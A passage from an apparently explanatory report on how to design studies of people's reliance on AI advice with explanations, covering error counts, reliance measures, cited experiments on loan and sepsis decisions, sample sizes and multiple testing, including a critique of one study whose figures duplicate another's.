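Showing each person more AI errors also reduces the number of people a study needs. Suppose officers' true RSR averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each officer had seven usable cases instead of two, researchers could estimate the average equally well with about half as many officers. Going from seven to 14 would reduce the number of officers by only another fifth and double the length of the main task. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people 30 problems with an AI that was 71% or 64% accurate, so each participant also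 saw around nine to eleven errors.

The errors should be the model's own mistakes, so that the charts are the ones officers would see at work. They should include easy and hard cases, with three or four errors in each block. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed an AI's identification of insects and other arthropods in 40 trials, and the order of the trials significantly affected their average trust. If most of the errors came early, they could lower trust for the rest of the session.

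Ten errors in 30 cases is more than three times the model's normal error rate, and this difference can change which version looks better. The figures below are invented.

| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 84% | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| Advice with chart | 90% | 40% | 73% | 85% |

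The chart slightly lowers accuracy in the study but would raise it by four points at the model's normal error rate. The researchers should therefore name the last column as the primary outcome before they collect data. They should also report accuracy on the AI's errors, because the bank may not want a chart that makes officers miss more of those errors. The projection assumes that officers would be just as careful if errors were rarer.

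### Two studies that combined measures

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured understanding, the usefulness of explanations, trust, reliance and accuracy in one experiment. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was 70% accurate. One group saw no explanations. The other groups explored explanations through a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, a similar chat that steered them back to the factors they had used themselves, or a chat run by GPT-4. The table leaves out the steered chat, whose results were close to those of the chat with fixed options.

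| | No explanation | Dashboard | Fixed chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

People with explanations followed the AI's advice more, and they abandoned many more right answers to follow wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did two of the three trust scores. The third, which covers how understandable and predictable the AI seems, was higher with the dashboard and the two chats that did not use GPT-4. People rated the explanations about equally useful whichever interface they used. A researcher who had collected only accuracy and ratings would have missed the rise in over-reliance.

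The GPT-4 group did worst on the objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features that people named as most important to their own decisions with the features that mattered most to the AI. Even someone who understood the AI perfectly would score badly on this measure if they disagreed with it. The very low RSR in the GPT-4 group also needs confirmation, because the researchers added that group after registering their plan and each person saw only three AI errors.

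*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, published in August 2026) describes an experiment with 57 people who had experience of AI. Participants checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, with no explanation, a dashboard or a chat run by a Llama model. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six, and they included confident mistakes so that participants couldn't rely on the AI's confidence alone.

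Participants rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 vs. 3.90), understanding (3.78 vs. 3.68) and trust (4.23 vs. 4.20). But RSR was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fluent answers may make wrong advice easier to accept.

The reliance figures can't count as independent evidence because they are the same as those in the loan study. Across five measures and three groups, 13 of the 15 averages match, as do all 15 standard deviations and all five test statistics. Only the average accuracies for the dashboard and the chat differ (74% and 71%, against 65% and 63%). Nguyen and colleagues don't cite the loan study or explain the match.

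The statistics also don't fit a study of 57 people. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic of roughly 10 for RSR, but the paper gives 38.26. The loan study's five groups and 306 people would produce about 38. The drone study's results on reliance are best set aside until someone explains the overlap.

Its design is still a useful example because it includes a faithfulness check alongside the user measures. The researchers describe a deletion test on up to five of the highest-ranked features, but they don't report the score.

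### Who takes part, and with what AI

Most evidence on reliance comes from people who don't do the job in question. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI, which lets researchers control the AI's errors, but the errors and explanations may not resemble those of a real model. These studies can show how an explanation might mislead someone, but they are weak evidence of how often it would mislead a loan officer or a doctor.

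Of the 65 studies that Mangold and colleagues sampled, 31 involved only lay people, 18 only domain experts and 13 both. A much larger share of the healthcare studies included experts. People with medical training took part in 75 of the 82, partly because the reviewers excluded studies with a simulated AI or with participants who had no relevant knowledge. Only three of the 82 examined how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations.

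Studies with professionals are often small. The healthcare studies had 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. A study with two groups of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. Researchers would need about 1,940 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis, which was 0.09 standard deviations. A null result from 30 doctors therefore doesn't show that an explanation is useless. The healthcare reviewers recommend thorough interviews when researchers can't find enough participants for a quantitative study.

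But larger studies of professionals are possible. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues recruited 228 US critical care physicians in about seven weeks. Each physician chose treatments for up to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. The study compared forms of advice, not explanations, but it shows how to combine one main outcome with several supporting measures.

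The researchers registered the primary outcome in advance as the quality of the decisions, rated by five sepsis experts. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the AI would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

The secondary measures suggest how physicians overcame the poor advice. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in only 26.8% of decisions. When its advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different dose, 38.8% of the time, and these choices were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Some of these physicians had probably used the AI's advice as a starting point, but a measure that recorded only acceptance or rejection would have counted their choices as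 rejections.

The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that pace, 30 cases would take 53 minutes, not counting any questionnaires. Researchers working with doctors may have to split the cases over two sessions, or show each doctor fewer errors and recruit more doctors.

### Objections to measuring more

Accuracy, RAIR, RSR and decision time all come from the same 30 decisions in the lending study, so measuring all four doesn't make it longer. The ratings in steps 4 and 5 add 22 questions, which would take about three minutes at eight seconds each. The cases take up most of the time. Long studies can tire people and make them answer carelessly, but participants can cope with a fair number of cases. People in *More Isn't Always Better* made 50 predictions with AI advice and also rated their confidence and their impressions of the AI. If officers have less time, the researchers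 can drop the measures they ranked lowest.

Chance findings are a more serious problem. If an explanation has no effect on ten unrelated outcomes and researchers test each at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Naming one primary outcome in advance prevents them from picking whichever result looks best. They can use the other measures to interpret the main result, or test those measures at a stricter threshold. In the loan study, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju marked which results passed a threshold of 1.25%. The differences in RSR passed easily, but those in RAIR failed (p = 0.026).

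Combining all the measures into a single score would hide the conflicts that a broad study can reveal. RAIR was 0.25 higher and RSR was 0.34 lower in the fixed-chat group than in the group without explanations. Their average was about 0.42 rather than 0.46, which would make the explanations appear to have had little effect. Mangold and colleagues call for a broad evaluation, but this doesn't require a combined score. If the bank needs one figure to make a decision, it can compare the total cost of officers' mistakes with and without the chart.

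A list of measures drawn from past studies shows what developers chose to measure, which may not be what users need. Mangold and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they did not check their list against requirements gathered from users. They argue that existing practice is a sound starting point because developers choose questions that matter for improving their systems. That is a reason to start with the list, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. The healthcare reviewers' advice has the same limitation, because they also based it on patterns in past studies.

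Interviews can reveal what such a list leaves out. In some of the healthcare studies, clinicians mentioned time pressure or said they lacked information about how certain the AI was. Mangold and colleagues recommend finding out what users need before building the system, so the bank could talk to a few officers first. If the officers said their main difficulty was explaining refusals to customers, none of the measures in the worked design would cover it. The researchers would have to test whether customers left the conversation knowing why the bank had refused them and what they could change.
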